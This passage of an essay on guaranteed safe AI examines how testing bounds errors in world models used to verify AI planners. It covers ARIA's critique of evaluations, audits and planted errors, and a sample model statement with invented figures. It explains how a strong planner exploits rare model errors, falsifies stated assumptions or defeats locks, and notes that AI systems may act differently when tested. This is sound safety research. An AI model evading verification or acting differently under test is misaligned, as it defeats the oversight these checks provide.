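|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The formula multiplies the chances of being right at successive steps, so ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model was right at all the earlier ones. If testers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, they have to add those chances, and the lower bound on the chance of no errors is 1 − nε. With an ε of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, that bound is zero instead of 37%.

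If ε comes from the rule of three, a guarantee of 99% over n steps requires about 300n clean tests, even if every tested step counts as an independent test. On a real robot, that means about 300 hours of testing for each hour of guaranteed operation.

### When the planner chooses the steps

ε has to hold for the steps that the planner chooses, not just for the falsifier's tests. Suppose 100,000 clean random tests support an ε of 3 in 100,000, which gives a bound of 97% over 1,000 steps. If the planner produces some steps 20 times as often as the falsifier did, ε could be 20 times as high, and the bound falls to 55%.

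The error rate measured on random plans may not predict the error rate of a planner that searches hard. If the model badly overrates 1 candidate plan in 100,000, random testing would suggest an error rate ε of 0.00001 per plan, which gives a lower bound of 99% on the chance that none of 1,000 plans is badly overrated. But a planner that compares a million candidates for each plan it chooses will find and choose an overrated one almost every time. For that planner, ε is close to 1 and the bound is close to zero.

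Testing the frozen planner on independently drawn goals can put an upper bound on ε, the probability that a plan is a counterexample. If 30,000 such plans produce no counterexample, then with 95% confidence ε is at most 1 in 10,000, and the chance that 100 new plans contain no counterexample is at least 99%. These bounds hold only until the planner, the model or the distribution of goals changes.

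The error rate on ordinary plans does not matter for a planner strong enough to find any error that exists. Such a planner exploits any dangerous error within its reach almost at once, so the chance that it operates safely is roughly the chance that the model contains no such error, provided the model stays accurate. In the example with a 50% prior and 10,000 random plans, that chance is 52.5%. Raising it requires a search that is more likely to detect such errors.

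Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system operate for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but a new proof that uses the same world model is subject to the same errors. Without new evidence about the model, 100 periods of 100 steps are as risky as one period of 10,000.

### ARIA's criticism of evaluations and red-teaming

In the first version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Dalrymple criticises two standard ways of testing AI models. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. This can reveal problems, but finding none gives very little confidence that the model is safe, because users may prompt it in ways the questions don't cover or build software that calls it repeatedly, which multiplies the possibilities. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers,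 but they can't try everything. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit for every starting condition in an infinite family.

The criticism seems to apply to world models too. A falsification campaign is also a finite set of tests, and a planner can combine actions in ways the tests don't cover, much as users do with prompts.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of checking an AI system from level 0 to level 10, and consider level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. Level 8 requires a formula for how much a finite run has not covered. Randomised tests are at level 3, and fuzzing is at levels 4 and 5. Most falsification campaigns use methods of these kinds, so a level 9 proof could depend on a world model tested only at level 4.

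World models have some advantages as test subjects. Dalrymple and colleagues note that experiments can hardly rule out that an AI system recognises a test and behaves differently during it. A world model written as a set of equations can't do that, and experts can read it as well as test it. Developers can also reuse the recorded true outcomes to test later versions, so they can justify a larger testing campaign. These advantages shrink if the world model is a large neural network that nobody can read.

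### Whether any model can be accurate enough

Some critics doubt that a model of the physical world can ever support a guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a supporter of the approach, collects their objections. They argue that a proof applies only to a simplified representation of the world, and that predictions depend on starting conditions that nobody can measure completely. They also consider success with software a poor guide to physical systems. For example, engineers had a guarantee that the software on the Perseverance rover's Mars lander would run as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land safely.

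*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also says that the gap between simulation and reality can never be fully closed, although it recommends combining learned models with formal verification.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, the world must be predictable enough for someone to build a sufficiently accurate model. If nobody can build one, probably no other method can ensure that the AI meets its specification either.

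This reply shows at most that an accurate model is possible. A powerful AI could have such a model even if the people who write and audit the gatekeeper's model do not, and their tests would then be weakest against the planner that most needs checking.

Dalrymple and colleagues also draw on the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That is good evidence that theory can achieve what trial and error did not. But a planner may search for the one error in a world model, whereas traffic doesn't search for the one load that a bridge's engineers miscalculated.

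### Audited models

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that human experts can audit the world model. An audit is another search for errors, so testers can also use planted errors to measure its detection probability. If auditors catch 80% of errors and the test campaign catches 90%, 2% escape both if the two miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same difficult cases, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, the share could be as high as 10%.

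Testers also need to measure an auditor's false alarms, because an auditor who objects to everything will catch every planted error. In *SoundnessBench*, AI models told to judge aggressively rejected an average of 61.3% of the proposals from papers that conferences had selected for distinction.

A stronger planner can't exploit a correct equation, but it is more likely to find an effect that both the auditors and the falsifier left out.

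*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) favours learned models whose simplifications have a measurable error, which the verifier could then use. But if developers measure the error as an average over certain actions, the error can be larger for a planner that prefers other actions.

### Models wide enough to contain the truth

Another reply is that a model can be right without being exact. In the essay's example, a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the true outcome is always one the model allows, developers need neither an ε nor a density ratio.

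When a world model predicts a set of possible outcomes, the claim to test is that the set contains the true outcome. The probability p that this claim is false, before any testing, depends on how wide the set is. If the set allows for pedestrians moving at up to 15 metres per second, p is close to zero, because nobody has ever run that fast. With a more practical limit of 3 metres per second, p is close to 1, because many people can run faster than that. If the set is too narrow anywhere, a stronger planner is more likely to find a plan whose outcome falls outside it.

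Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that drafted the paper, doubts that developers can make sets both wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. In a comment on the essay, he calls the claim that they can "risible" and asks for a demonstration project. He also complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when they argue the approach is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when they argue it is needed.

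The essay concedes part of this, recommending the approach for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It also describes how a program could guarantee that a virus can't infect people. The program would check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pairing might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a human body. If the check is sound, even a strong planner can't get a virus that can infect people through it. The planner could still propose a virus that destroys crops, because the guarantee covers only human infection.

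Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, answers Hatfield-Dodds by reducing what the model has to predict. If a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, it doesn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous. The world model then has to describe the machine and the lock that restricts it to the approved list, which is far easier than describing human biology. A stronger planner would have to defeat the lock or find a harmful use for approved sequences, so testers know to look for ways to do either.

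This seems to me the most promising reply, but it works by narrowing the guarantee, which then does not cover most of the open-ended tasks people want from advanced AI.

### Explicit assumptions

Defenders also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, likewise asks for models that represent the conditions under which a safety claim remains valid. Testers can check a written assumption, such as a minimum visibility for a self-driving car, and a monitor can track whether it holds.

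A planner can make a stated assumption false through its own actions. Suppose a warehouse model assumes that no more than three robots use a corridor at once. A planner that controls the whole fleet may send a fourth because the model, which leaves out congestion, predicts a faster delivery. Dalrymple and colleagues address a similar problem in models based on physics by having the specification require that the system stay where the theory is accurate. The same requirement would block the fourth robot, but not a plan that violates an assumption nobody has noticed.

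Omohundro expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every vulnerability in a system that has no safety proof. By the same reasoning, they may also find the false assumptions that a safety proof relies on.

### A model statement

A campaign report should claim no more than its evidence supports and say when that claim lapses. It also has to name the reference the model was checked against, because a test can miss errors that the reference shares. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Zegart gives the example of a self-driving car trained and tested in the same flawed simulation. The conditions under which the claim lapses should include wear as well as deliberate changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that fatigue in a structure or deformation from heat can undermine a guarantee about how a machine behaves.

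For the delivery robot, a statement might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The testers looked for plans on which version 3.2 of the world model mispredicts the robot's position by more than half a metre, on dry and wet pavements in the city centre, and found none. In use, the planner compares 9,000 candidates per plan. The testers ran it with up to 90,000, with full access to the model's internals, and also ran an evolutionary search that rewarded large prediction errors. The planner made 6,000 of the test plans at its deployed settings, for goals drawn at random from last year's deliveries. The testers checked these against a simulator that shares no training data with the model. With 95% confidence, the model's predictions differ from the simulator's by more than half a metre on at most 1 such plan in 2,000. The testers also carried out 300 of these plans, chosen at random, on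 a real robot and found no error, which gives a real-world limit of 1 plan in 100. The chance of completing 100 deliveries without an error could therefore be as low as 37%, so the results support a supervised trial but not unsupervised operation. An outside team planted 40 errors, each in a separate copy of the model, and the search found 36, which puts its chance of detecting such an error between 76% and 97%. All four missed errors involved a second robot nearby, so this statement does not cover plans that bring two robots within 2 metres of each other. The testers do not claim that the model has no errors, or that a stronger planner would find none. This statement expires after six months, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the planner, the goals, the robot or the area it serves, if more than 1% of a week's plans fall outside the tested range, or if a robot in service ends up more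 than half a metre from its predicted position.
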